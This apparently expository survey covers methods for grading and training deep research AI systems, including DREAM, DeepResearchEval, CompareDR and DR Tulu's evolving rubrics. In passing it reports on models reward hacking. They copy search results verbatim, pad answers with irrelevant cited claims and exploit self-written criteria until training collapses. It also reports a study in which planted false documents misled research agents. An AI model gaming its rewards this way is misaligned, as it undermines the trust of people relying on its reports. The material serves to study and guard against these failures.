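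A better judge might narrow the gap on single reports. Overall agreement stayed between 51.5% and 57.1% when other 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash. *CompareDR*, from November 2026, did considerably better with GPT-5.5. Its method scores each report against fixed criteria, compares the two reports directly, and looks up claims that could change the verdict. It matched people's preferences on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86%, with ties as a possible answer. The pairs covered small, medium and large differences in score, so easy cases alone don't account for the result. But the reports and raters were also different, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the method.

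## DREAM: graders that search the web

Experts can reasonably disagree about which of two reports is better, but a report that gives last year's deadline as the current one is wrong. A grader can catch that error only if it knows the new deadline. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built DREAM (Deep Research Evaluation with Agentic Metrics), a grader that searches the web for such facts. They presented it in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

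DREAM is based on capability parity, the principle that a grader should have abilities similar to those of the system it grades, including the ability to search, check claims and reason about evidence. Most benchmarks break this rule, because the system can search the web and the judge can't. Ben Avraham and colleagues argue that such a judge can give a fluent, well-cited report a high score even if its facts are obsolete or its logic is poor.

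DREAM assigns each measure to the simplest grader that can handle it. This is more sensible than applying the principle literally, because a judge doesn't need a search engine to see that a report is badly organized.

### How DREAM grades a report

In the first phase, an agent researches the question using web search and, where useful, collections of papers and code. It then writes yes-or-no checks on the facts a good answer must contain. It also writes reasoning probes, which each pair a hard question with a plan for what to extract from the report, what to look up elsewhere and how to compare the two. Four other measures are the same for every question.

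In the second phase, DREAM grades the report with three kinds of grader: a plain language model, an agent that searches, and a workflow in which a model follows a fixed sequence of steps.

| Measure | Grader | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Key-information coverage | Plain model | Counts the share of yes-or-no checks the report passes |
| Writing quality | Plain model | Rates ideas, organization and sentence fluency |
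| Reasoning quality | Searching agent | Follows the plan, starting at 10 and deducting points for gaps in logic or ignored counter-evidence |
| Factuality | Workflow | Checks the report's 30 most important claims against web pages |
| Citation integrity | Workflow | Combines how many claims have citations with how well the cited pages support them |
| Domain authority | Workflow | Rates the reputation of each cited website |

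The coverage checks are a static rubric, because the agent sets them before it sees any report. Their novelty is that they come from search results. DREAM therefore tests the premise that grading needs current knowledge, but provides little evidence on whether criteria should change as new answers appear.

The factuality workflow tries to avoid searching only for agreement. If a report claims that inflation dropped to 2%, the workflow searches for "current inflation rate" and leaves out the figure. It then goes through the results twice, once for passages that confirm the claim and once for passages that contradict it. A judge labels the claim supported, partially supported, contradicted or unverifiable, and the score is:

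$$F=\frac{N_{\text{supported}}+0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{supported}}+N_{\text{partial}}+N_{\text{contradicted}}}$$

The score excludes unverifiable claims. Suppose a report makes 30 claims, and the evidence supports 6, partially supports 2 and contradicts 2, leaving 20 unverifiable. The report scores 7/10, or 70%, although the workflow fully confirmed only a fifth of its claims.

### Outdated reports

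To show how DREAM's checks differ from closed-book criteria, Ben Avraham and colleagues use a request for an update on TikTok's legal status in the United States. American law required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or face a ban, and the update should include how close the deadline is. The left column paraphrases criteria from RACE, the part of DeepResearch Bench that scores a report relative to a reference. The right column paraphrases the checks that DREAM's agent wrote in December 2025.

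| RACE criterion | DREAM check |
|---|---|
| Identifies the law behind the potential ban and explains its main provisions | Names the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act |
| Gives the initial deadline and explains how extensions work | States that the current deadline is 23 January 2026 |
| Discusses the lawsuits against the law | Mentions that the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 |
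| Analyses the practical barriers to a sale | States that ByteDance will keep 19.9% of a new joint venture |

A report from early 2025 could meet every criterion on the left but would fail the checks on the current deadline and the joint venture, because both date from later in the year.

To measure the effect, the researchers picked 20 questions with fast-changing answers, on subjects such as the war in Sudan, Disney's next chief executive and the supply of weight-loss drugs. An open-source research system wrote three reports on each. For one report, the system could use anything available in December 2025. For the other two, the researchers told it to observe a cutoff, 1 January 2025 for one and 1 January 2024 for the other, and filtered out newer search results.

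| Average score | December 2025 | January 2025 | January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREAM coverage | 79.35 | 44.80 | 22.34 |
| RACE comprehensiveness | 50.02 | 50.04 | 44.81 |
| RACE insight | 50.54 | 48.78 | 41.68 |

These averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. RACE's ratio compresses differences, so a loss of a few points means more than it would on DREAM's scale. One strange result also raises the January 2025 average for comprehensiveness. On a question about an American Bitcoin reserve, the older report scored 79 and the current one 48. Without that question, the average falls from 50.1 to 48.5, so the older reports earned roughly 6% fewer marks than the reference.

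Counting the questions on which the older report scored lower avoids both problems. DREAM's coverage score was lower for the January 2025 report than for the current one on 18 of the 20 questions. RACE's comprehensiveness score was lower on 10, as many as expected by chance, and its insight score was lower on 13. On the TikTok question, both RACE scores were higher for the older report, although it could not have included the current deadline. DREAM's coverage score was 96 for the current report and 50 for the older one. Even with only 20 questions, this is good evidence that RACE misses outdated facts.

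The test is weaker evidence that DREAM grades well, because its design guarantees part of DREAM's success. The checks come from pages that were current in December 2025, so a report written without pages from that year is bound to fail some of them. At least 7 of the 14 TikTok checks concern events in 2025. Penalizing a report for missing these events is fair when the user wants current information. But the researchers chose all 20 questions because their answers change quickly, and such questions may be a small part of what people ask, as they are in ResearchRubrics. The test doesn't show whether DREAM also penalizes older reports on questions where nothing important has changed.

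The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because DREAM's checks are both narrower and more current than RACE's criteria. A model without search could write equally narrow checks, but on the TikTok question it might require the old deadline and fail the correct report. Vague criteria are less likely to fail a correct report than specific ones based on wrong information, but they let outdated answers pass.

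Specific checks also go out of date. One of the TikTok checks requires the report to convey that about 31 days remain until the deadline, so a correct report written two weeks later would fail it. The agent can write new checks whenever someone runs the test, but then scores from different dates are based on different criteria. RACE's criteria stay usable for longer because they contain no dates.

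The judge that applies DREAM's coverage checks has no search tool. It still penalized the old reports because the checks already contained the current facts.

### Flawed reasoning and false claims

A second experiment tested whether the graders could detect flawed reasoning. For each of ten questions, such as how a 10% price cut would affect next month's sales, the researchers produced a sound report and a flawed one from the same sources. The flawed version was just as fluent but contained circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences or cherry-picked evidence. DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower on average for the flawed reports, compared with 9% lower for RACE, which sometimes gave the flawed report the higher score.

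The difference is smaller than it looks. If the sound report scores about 50 on RACE, a 9% drop lowers its score to 45.5, which means it earns about 17% fewer marks relative to the reference. DREAM's score still falls more than twice as much, but its reasoning measure deducts points for the same kinds of fault that the researchers planted. Flaws that arise naturally may be subtler, or mixed with good arguments.

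It is also unclear how much search contributed, because the experiment didn't include a model without search that had the same probes and the same instructions to deduct points. Cherry-picking may be hard to spot without knowing what the report left out, but a careful reader can find a circular argument in the text alone.

The third experiment tested false claims that their citations support. The researchers assembled 15 pairs of claims, one true and one false on the same topic, with a web page supporting each claim. They started with the 15 true claims and replaced more and more of them with the false versions. The score from FACT, DeepResearch Bench's citation check, stayed at about 100% throughout. DREAM's factuality score fell almost in proportion to the number of false claims.

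This result was almost inevitable, since FACT checks only whether the cited page supports the claim and the researchers chose pages that did. The result confirms in practice that a report full of falsehoods can get a perfect citation score. It doesn't show that a grader must search to catch them, because the experiment had no judge that assessed truth without searching. The false claims include that the Earth is flat, that NASA staged the moon landings and that people use only 10% of their brains, and a language model would recognize most of these as false from memory.

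A few pairs are also less clear-cut than the test requires. In one, the false claim is that about 46% of bitcoin transactions involve illegal activity, and the true claim is that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transaction volume. These don't directly contradict each other, because the first figure counts bitcoin transactions and the second measures value across all cryptocurrencies. The researchers also gave the graders the claims directly, so the experiment skips a hard part of grading a real report, which is deciding which 30 claims to check.

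### Criteria written with and without search

The clearest evidence about search comes from a study in which experts and non-experts rated criteria (checks and probes) from three sources: a model that wrote them in one step, an agent that worked in several steps without search, and the same agent with search. The two agents differ only in access to outside information.

| Rating, from 0 to 1 | One step | Agent without search | Agent with search |
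|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage checks: relevance | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Coverage checks: verifiability | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Reasoning probes: relevance | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reasoning probes: verifiability | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

A question is verifiable if someone could settle it objectively from accessible evidence or clear logic. Search raised verifiability by 0.16 for the coverage checks and 0.13 for the probes, but raised relevance by only 0.05 or 0.06. As in ResearchQA, a model working from memory seems to be fairly good at identifying which subjects matter, but worse at supplying facts to test.

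Highly rated criteria don't guarantee accurate grades. Ben Avraham and colleagues don't directly test DREAM's grades against people's judgments. Their closest test is for writing quality, where they compare DREAM's rankings with those from RACE, which they treat as a stand-in for human preference, and find an average correlation of 0.6.

DREAM also graded three open-source research systems, and the results show that a system's factuality and citation scores can differ widely. On DeepResearch Bench's English questions, Alibaba's Tongyi system cited nothing, so a citation check alone would have had nothing to grade. It scored 0 for citation integrity but had the highest factuality score, 58.6. LangChain's system had the best citation score and the lowest factuality score, 46.0.

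Replacing the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with either of two other models left the ranking of the three systems unchanged on every measure except writing quality. The scores were less stable than the rankings. One system scored 9 for the authority of its sources with the original judge and 61 with another.

### Checking claims that have no citation

*DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used search to fact-check 100 reports from each of nine commercial systems. A program splits each report into passages and picks out statements about numbers, dates, events, places and people, whether or not they have citations. An agent running on GPT-5-mini then searches the web and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. A statement that mixes accurate and inaccurate details counts as wrong.

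A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the report's quality out of 10 without searching the web. It is instructed to leave factual accuracy to the other grader, so the two results can be compared. The last column is calculated from the published counts and leaves out unknown statements, as DREAM's formula does.

| System (2025) | Quality | Statements checked per report | Right, of all statements | Right, of those labelled right or wrong |
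|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 8.51 | 87 | 76.6% | 94% |
| Claude | 7.53 | 57 | 60.7% | 85% |
| OpenAI | 7.28 | 46 | 76.2% | 93% |
| Qwen | 7.17 | 37 | 72.4% | 89% |
| Doubao | 7.06 | 81 | 69.5% | 88% |
| Grok | 6.92 | 47 | 61.8% | 84% |
| Perplexity | 6.86 | 61 | 58.9% | 80% |
| Manus | 5.95 | 58 | 82.3% | 96% |
| DeepSeek | 5.25 | 25 | 76.4% | 91% |

The quality and accuracy rankings are almost unrelated. Manus came second to last for quality but first for accuracy, while Claude came second for quality but second to last for accuracy. A user who saw only the quality scores would learn very little about which system gets its facts right.

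Accuracy scores depend heavily on how unknown statements are counted, though the order of the systems hardly changes. Claude's reports score 61% if unknown statements count as failures and 85% if they are excluded. Every system has more unknown statements than wrong ones, so much of the apparent inaccuracy arises because the checker didn't find enough evidence, or because the report didn't rely on anything a checker could find.

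To test the checking agent, four experts labelled 80 statements, with wrong and unknown merged into one category. They agreed with the agent on 73%, but they would have agreed on 58% by chance if the experts and the agent each accepted about 70% of statements, the agent's average across all nine systems.

Some of the disagreements were the experts' mistakes. Wang and colleagues had an expert, assisted by GPT-5.2, re-examine 20 of them, and the expert found that the agent was right in 14. In one, a report said that DeepSeek had trained a model with "2,788M" hours of computing on graphics chips. The human annotator had accepted this, but the agent found the original paper, which gives 2.788 million hours, a thousandth as many. The agent's true accuracy is therefore probably above 73%, but the second review wasn't independent of language models, and it left out the cases where agent and expert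 had agreed and might both have been wrong.

The agent also makes mistakes. It sometimes requires too much proof, as when it labelled a price range for medical software unknown because no authoritative body had confirmed it, although the original source gave exactly that range. The paper presents a more worrying case as an ordinary example of the agent's output. A report stated that China produces two-thirds of the world's consumer electronics, and the agent labelled this wrong, mainly because a consultancy put China's share of exports at 42%. But a country can make far more than it exports, so the evidence doesn't settle the question.

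In that case search returned a relevant page, but the agent misread its bearing on the claim. Capability parity gives a grader access to evidence but doesn't ensure that it can use that evidence well. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) argues for measuring search and judgment separately, since developers can't tell from overall accuracy which one to improve. It compares fact-checkers on 293 claims, first with evidence that is easy to find and then with full collections, including some twenty million passages from Wikipedia. In one of its examples, the checker found the right source and still returned the wrong verdict.

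### Separate verdicts on support and truth

*CompareDR*, the benchmark from November 2026 that matched 69 of 80 human preferences, searches more sparingly. It looks up a claim only if the result could change the verdict on a criterion. The checker judges the citation first and isn't allowed to revise that verdict if it then searches further to decide whether the claim is true. A true claim with a bad citation therefore can't pass as well supported just because the checker found a better page. The judge uses both verdicts to reconsider the criterion that prompted the check, and doesn't score either one separately.

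The checks catch errors that a judge without search would be unlikely to see. A report on removing alcohol from wine described one machine, the spinning cone column, but cited a study of a different process. The judge lowered the relevant score from 4 to 3 out of 5. Another task limited research to the period before May 2024, and a report cited a study giving only the year. The checker found that the study had appeared in September, and the report again lost a point. In a third case, official documentation confirmed a technical explanation, and the score rose from 4 to 5.

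Yet the method matched human preferences on 69 of the 80 pairs, with or without the results of these checks. A GPT-5.5 judge that only compared the two full reports matched 67. By this measure, search did not improve agreement with humans, and the rest of the method improved it by two pairs.

The human choices may be a flawed standard. One reviewer made them from the question, some definitions and the two reports. If the reviewer didn't look up the sources, a report with a hidden error would have seemed as good as one without it, and a grader that found the error would get no credit. Agreement with the human choices was in fact lowest on evidence, at 59%. Preferences are a reasonable test of whether a grader knows what readers like, but a poor test of whether it can check facts. Testing that requires claims already known to be true or false.

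The checker's errors could also have reduced the benefit. An audit found that it sometimes mixed up publication years and sometimes, against its instructions, lowered a score because it couldn't open a source.

### Costs and shared sources

Ben Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that DREAM costs more and takes longer than a plain judge. It also depends on outside search services, which may be unavailable or return a biased selection of pages. They don't give the cost, but *CompareDR* gives an idea of the scale. Its checker used at least 108 million tokens (the word fragments language models read and write) on 360 reports, or about 300,000 per report, and it checked only selected claims. The comparisons and scoring used another 581 million. Wang and colleagues limit their agent to 30 rounds of searching and reading per passage, and still describe cost as an obstacle to large-scale use.

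A grader that searches the same web as the system may rely on the same bad page. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* shows how easily a system can be misled. The researchers wrote false but credible documents for DeepResearch Bench's tasks and added them to the search results of several systems. No report adopted the false conclusion without such a document, but an average of 54.7% did when a single one was added. The document's position in the search results made little difference.

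They then added a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. It ran on the same model as the system and searched the same results, including the planted document. This reduced the number of reports with the false conclusion but didn't eliminate them. Five models with search had examined the documents beforehand, and the researchers had kept only those that all five identified as misleading. Because of that selection, comparing those models with the agents isn't entirely fair, but the comparison still suggests that a model may reject a document when its only job is to check it, yet accept the same document during a long investigation.

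DREAM's neutral queries and its search for contradicting passages give some protection against false web pages when it checks a report's claims. They don't help if a false page is the only one on the subject. False pages are a greater risk to the coverage checks, because the agent that writes those checks does open-ended research. If it relies on a false page, the error becomes a required fact, and every report that gets the fact right loses a point.

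## DR Tulu: rubrics built from search results and revised during training

DREAM uses a search engine to write its criteria, but fixes them before it receives a report. Shao and colleagues also start from search results, but they keep revising the criteria during training as the model produces new answers. They used this method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, to train DR Tulu, an open deep research model with eight billion parameters.

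In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each one a score called a reward. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

This makes gaps in a rubric more harmful than they are on a benchmark. If the reward has no penalty for copied text, and copying raises another part of the score, the model will copy more as training goes on. Shao and colleagues give two examples of such reward hacking. A model can copy search results word for word, which practically guarantees that the citation supports the sentence. It can also write one very long paragraph to collect rubric points, then add irrelevant statements with citations to collect the separate reward for citing well.

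### How the rubric changes

Before reinforcement learning, DR Tulu learned the basics of searching and citing from about 16,000 examples that GPT-5 produced. Each question's rubric then develops as follows.

1. Before training starts, a program searches for the question on the web or in a collection of scientific papers. A language model reads the top ten results and writes the first criteria, at least five of them essential, and links each one to passages in the results. These criteria are permanent.
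2. Each time the question comes up in training, DR Tulu searches and writes eight answers to it.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the question, the eight answers, the material that DR Tulu found and the current criteria. It writes positive criteria for strengths or facts that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and negative criteria for bad habits.
4. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, judges the final answers against all the criteria, old and new. The resulting scores, plus small rewards for format, searching and citations, update DR Tulu.
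5. The program drops any temporary criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the others by how widely the scores spread, and keeps at most five.

For about 4,000 of the roughly 9,000 training questions, only the temporary criteria draw on search results. These questions came from an existing dataset that already had rubrics, which Shao and colleagues kept as the permanent criteria. A model had written those rubrics from reference answers by OpenAI's o3.

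### Four answers and three criteria

Suppose the question is about the pay transparency law. To keep the example small, there are four answers instead of eight, and the permanent criteria and extra rewards are left out. The rubric has three temporary criteria, and the last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | Spread |
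|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defines pay transparency | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions that a court suspended part of the law | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copies search results word for word | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Reward | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | |

The training algorithm is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It uses rewards only to compare answers to the same question. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, which uses the same algorithm, gives the adjustment as:

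$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers. The mean reward in the example is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.415, so A and B each get +0.90, C gets −0.30 and D gets −1.51. Training makes answers like A and B more likely and answers like D much less likely.

Dropping the first criterion saves the judge some work and does not change the result at this step. Without it, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and −1. The gaps between them and their standard deviation would both double, so the adjusted values would be the same. The other two criteria are kept because the limit is five.

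One weakness of the filter is that it ranks criteria by spread instead of importance. On a yes-or-no criterion, the spread is widest when half of the answers pass, so a criterion that catches a serious fault in one of eight answers ranks below a trivial one that half of them meet. If there are more than five candidates, the filter may drop the criterion for the serious fault. It also drops a criterion once all the answers meet it. If the model later stops meeting it, GPT-4.1 has to detect the failure and write the criterion again. The filter can't drop the permanent criteria, but they cover only what the first search found.

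Changing the criteria also makes rewards from different points in training hard to compare. The filter favors criteria on which the current answers score differently, so the average reward could stay level while the answers improve. This matters little for training itself, because GRPO compares only answers that the judge has scored against the same criteria. Shao and colleagues also track the reward from the permanent criteria separately, which gives a steadier measure of progress. Changing criteria would be a serious problem for a leaderboard, because systems tested in May and November would be scored with different rubrics.

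### Specific and accurate criteria

In their 2025 preprint, Shao and colleagues compare the criteria before comparing the models trained on them. They call a criterion assertive if it states concretely what the answer must contain, as in "The response should mention benchmarks A and B", and descriptive if it only asks the answer to discuss benchmarks. A language model sorted the criteria into these two types and checked the assertive ones for accuracy.

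| Type of rubric | Assertive criteria | Accuracy of assertive criteria |
|---|---|---|
| General, the same for every question | 0% | – |
| Closed-book, written for each question | 22% | 94% |
| Permanent, written from search results | 56% | 97% |
| Temporary, written during training | 52% | 100% |

The closed-book criteria were mostly accurate, so search helped mainly by making them more specific. This fits the earlier findings on ResearchQA and DREAM. Vague criteria are a particular problem in training because a model can satisfy them by mentioning a subject in passing or making something up about it.

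Specific criteria can also do harm when they are wrong. If 3% of the assertive permanent criteria contain an error, each of those criteria rewards its error every time the question comes up. A language model did the checking, so the true share could be higher or lower.

### Static rubrics after 500 steps

Shao and colleagues tested whether better criteria produce a better model by training copies of one starting model for 500 steps with three kinds of static rubric. The general rubric covers comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factuality and coherence, and is the same for every question. The other two are specific to each question, one written without search and the other from search results.

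The preprint gives the scores on each benchmark. HealthBench, the only one new here, consists of medical questions with criteria written by experts.

| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 69.6 | 39.4 | 55.0 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 53.9 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 55.2 |
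| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

In the ICML version, the averages are 54.7 for the starting model, 54.8 for general rubrics, 55.6 for closed-book ones and 56.7 for search-based ones. The three types of rubric rank in the same order, but search-based rubrics lead closed-book ones by 1.1 points instead of 1.5.

The averages combine very different results on ScholarQA-CS2 and the other benchmarks. Training with each of the three rubrics raised the ScholarQA-CS2 score by 7 to 10 points, and the closed-book rubric raised it slightly more than the search-based one. All three lowered the ResearchQA score. They also lowered the average across the three benchmarks other than ScholarQA-CS2. On the preprint's figures, that average fell from 48.8 for the starting model to 48.0 with the search-based rubric, 45.8 with the closed-book rubric and 45.0 with the general rubric.

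The rubrics probably don't explain most of the rise on ScholarQA-CS2. Citations make up half of that benchmark's score, and the training setup included a separate citation reward for the first 650 steps with every rubric. The training questions in this experiment were also all scientific queries that people had typed into a research assistant, much like the questions in ScholarQA-CS2. This may be why even the model trained with the general rubric, which has no criterion about citations, gained 7 points there.

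These results only modestly support search-based criteria over closed-book ones, and they come from an early stage of training. In the full run, DeepResearch Bench scores looked flat at first and then rose, so a longer comparison might have produced different results.

### What revision adds

A second experiment, starting from a slightly different model, tested whether revising the criteria helps. One copy of the model trained for 650 steps on the permanent search-based criteria alone, and another on those plus the temporary ones.

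| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| Search-based, static | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Search-based, evolving | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

Evolving criteria scored 0.9 to 1.7 points higher than static criteria on three of the four benchmarks and slightly lower on HealthBench. The ICML version reports a gain of up to 2 points. In the preprint, static criteria account for 3.1 of the 4.0 points gained with evolving criteria, so most of the improvement at this stage didn't depend on revising the criteria.

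An average difference of 0.9 points is also small compared with ordinary variation. Shao and colleagues describe one training run for each condition, and two runs with the same rubric would not produce identical models. When they later changed only the program that fetches web pages for the finished DR Tulu, its average score changed by 0.5 points. ScholarQA-CS2 and DeepResearch Bench have only 100 questions each, so their scores are less stable than those on the other benchmarks.

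However, 650 steps may be too few to test revision fairly. In the main run, each question came up about once every 280 steps. If the experiment used the same set of questions, the model saw each one only two or three times, so each rubric had little chance to evolve. Shao and colleagues expect the gap to widen with longer training, but they stopped the comparison because of its cost.

A small case study shows the effect of revising the rubric more directly. The researchers trained a model on a single request, to write a survey paper about retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Some answers contained Python code. In one, the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire, because it wrote a program for cleaning and comparing survey responses. Few people would think to forbid Python in a rubric for a literature review.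 GPT-4.1, given answers that contained code, wrote criteria that penalized it, and code became less common than in a run with a static closed-book rubric.

This is a clear example of a fault that a rubric writer could catch only after seeing the answers. But it comes from one question, and the comparison was with closed-book criteria. It doesn't show how often such faults arise in normal training, or whether a general rule against irrelevant material would have worked as well.

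### The final model

The main run took 4,000 steps, 70 days and about 27,000 hours of processor time. DR Tulu's average on the four benchmarks rose from about 54 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 at the end. According to the ICML abstract of *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, this is 15.6 points above Alibaba's open Tongyi system and 0.7 above OpenAI's deep research system, which costs about a thousand times as much per query. In the preprint's table, GPT-5 with its own search tool averages 65.8.

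These scores are impressive for a model of this size, but they don't measure what evolving rubrics contribute. Nobody trained a comparable model for 4,000 steps on static criteria, so the rise of nearly 12 points combines the effects of search-based criteria, revision, the citation reward and long training. Shao and colleagues tested the citation reward by switching it off between steps 650 and 1,300. The average was 61.2 without it and 60.6 with it, so it wasn't driving the gains at that stage. However, both versions had trained with it up to step 650, and the team turned it back on near the end of the main run because citation quality had dropped.

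The four benchmarks also use largely fixed criteria. If static rubrics were a poor guide to quality, high scores on these benchmarks would be poor evidence that DR Tulu is good. The results fit better with a weaker claim, that static rubrics work reasonably well for measuring a model that hasn't trained on them, but less well as a training target.

Shao and colleagues also tested a version from step 1,000 without rubrics, on three sets of short factual questions where the judge compares each answer with a stored correct one. The average score rose from 58.0 before reinforcement learning to 62.4 after it, although all the questions in that stage of training called for long answers. This suggests that the model got better at finding facts, and didn't just learn to write answers that the judge scores highly.

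Shao and colleagues also built a test from 47 questions about disease-causing genetic variants, with answers that experts had agreed on. DR Tulu did better overall than Gemini 3 Pro with search, and was particularly good at connecting its sources. But GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave the experts' answer more often than DR Tulu did. The researchers attribute this to those models' greater capacity, which is plausible.

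Some results also suggest that the training reward isn't a reliable guide to quality. In one experiment, a model that skipped the preparatory training on GPT-5's examples earned a higher reward than one that had it, yet did much worse on the benchmarks. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to produce what GPT-4.1 mini, the training judge, scores highly, which differs from what the benchmarks' judges score highly. It also suggests that when all the answers are poor, the judge can distinguish them only by superficial features. Revising the criteria doesn't solve this problem, because the same judge applies the new ones. Within a single run, though, higher reward usually went with higher benchmark scores.

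DR Tulu also did worse when another team tested it. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, every system searched the same stored collection of documents instead of the live web.

| Test | ResearchQA before | ResearchQA after | DeepResearch Bench before | DeepResearch Bench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues' preprint | 68.5 | 74.3 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Stored documents | 66.7 | 67.1 | 39.8 | 35.5 |

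"Before" and "after" mean before and after reinforcement learning, which took 1,900 steps for the model in the preprint. With stored documents, the gain on ResearchQA nearly disappeared, and the score on DeepResearch Bench fell. DR Tulu had learned to use particular search tools, including one for scientific papers, and may have lost that advantage when given an unfamiliar tool. The team's own models, which it was comparing with DR Tulu, had also trained with the stored documents. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the gains carry over to other search tools.

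### Criteria written by a research agent

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, puts more research into the first set of criteria. Shao and colleagues write the permanent criteria after a single search. Here, an agent investigates the question for up to ten rounds, with later searches building on earlier findings. It is instructed to look for the facts needed for grading, the main points of dispute and the mistakes that models are likely to make. A model then turns this research into yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the share of them that an answer meets.

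The criteria stay fixed during training. One positive criterion, for example, is that the answer should cover at least two efficient versions of attention, a component of language models. A negative one is that it should not give a particular wrong formula for the computing time of standard attention. This negative criterion covers a mistake in advance, whereas DR Tulu's method would normally add such a criterion only after the mistake appeared.

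The team trained the same eight-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, using criteria from different sources. Some of the criteria already existed and came with the datasets that supplied the questions.

| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 |
| Existing criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 |
| Research by GPT-5 | 73.7 | 43.0 |
| Research by Gemini | 71.7 | 41.5 |
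| Research by the model in training, round 1 | 70.2 | 39.2 |
| Research by the model in training, round 3 | 72.4 | 39.5 |

Criteria based on GPT-5's research did about as well as the existing ones, which is useful because they need no human labour. But the experiment doesn't show that the research was necessary, because it didn't test criteria that GPT-5 wrote from memory. The differences between GPT-5, Gemini and the small model could come from how well each writes criteria as much as from what each found.

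The last two rows come from a cheaper variant in which the model in training researches and writes its own criteria. After each round, the improved model writes new criteria for the next one. To see how long this could continue, the team ran five rounds on a larger, 30-billion-parameter model. Its average on three research benchmarks peaked at 51.3, then fell to 22.7 after the fourth round, and the fifth round failed completely. The team attributes the collapse to reward hacking that builds up over the rounds, because a model that has learned to exploit its criteria then writes the next set.

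The collapse had a warning sign: the share of answers scoring either 0 or nearly 1 went from 10% in the first round to 5% in the second and 20% in the third. The team proposes stopping training when this share exceeds both 15% and twice the previous round's figure. This rule would have stopped training after the third round, when the average score was still about 51. It also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, but two models from the same family are limited evidence for a general rule.

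The collapse matters for the case for evolving rubrics because these criteria were grounded in search and new in every round, yet they didn't prevent reward hacking. An important difference is that in DR Tulu, a separate model, GPT-4.1, wrote the new criteria. A separate model doesn't acquire the trained model's flaws, although it may still fail to detect them.

### A rubric writer trained on human preferences

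Search results can supply facts for a rubric, but they don't show which qualities readers care about most. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, by researchers at Tencent, Fudan and Tsinghua, trains a model to write rubrics that match people's choices. The team collected 5,651 pairs of reports, and at least three of its 16 experts judged which report in each pair was better. Comparing reports is much less work than writing a rubric for every question, and the trained model can write rubrics for new questions.

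The rubric writer is also trained with reinforcement learning. It reads a question and writes weighted criteria, which a judge then uses to score both reports. The writer gets a reward of +1 if the report that most experts preferred scores higher, and −1 if it doesn't. A second judge adds a smaller reward for rubrics that look coherent and complete, and badly formatted rubrics are penalized.

On pairs that the writer had not seen, the team measured how often each method gave the higher score to the preferred report.

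| Method | Agreement with the experts' choice |
|---|---|
| General rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 scores each report without a rubric | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 writes a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained rubric writer | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than guessing. Having GPT-5 write a rubric for each question worked barely better than having it score the reports directly, so a question-specific rubric isn't necessarily an improvement. Training on human choices added another 5 percentage points, or about 28 pairs out of roughly 565.

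Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, which the paper treats as a practical upper limit for the rubric writer. The true limit is probably higher because the target combines several people's judgments, as in the test of RACE.

The team then used the rubrics to train Tongyi's deep research model. On DeepResearch Bench, the model scored 41.8 before this training, 42.9 after training with the general rubric, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the trained rubric writer's. The benchmark compresses differences, so the gap between the last two scores is larger than it looks. A report scoring 43.4 earned about 77% as many marks as the reference report, and one scoring 49.3 earned about 97%. This difference is much larger than any between rubrics in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

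It also came from criteria written without search. The rubric writer sees only the question and doesn't revise its criteria in response to new answers during training. On this benchmark, at least, learning what readers prefer helped more than search or revision did for Shao and colleagues, although the models and training setups were too different for a direct comparison.

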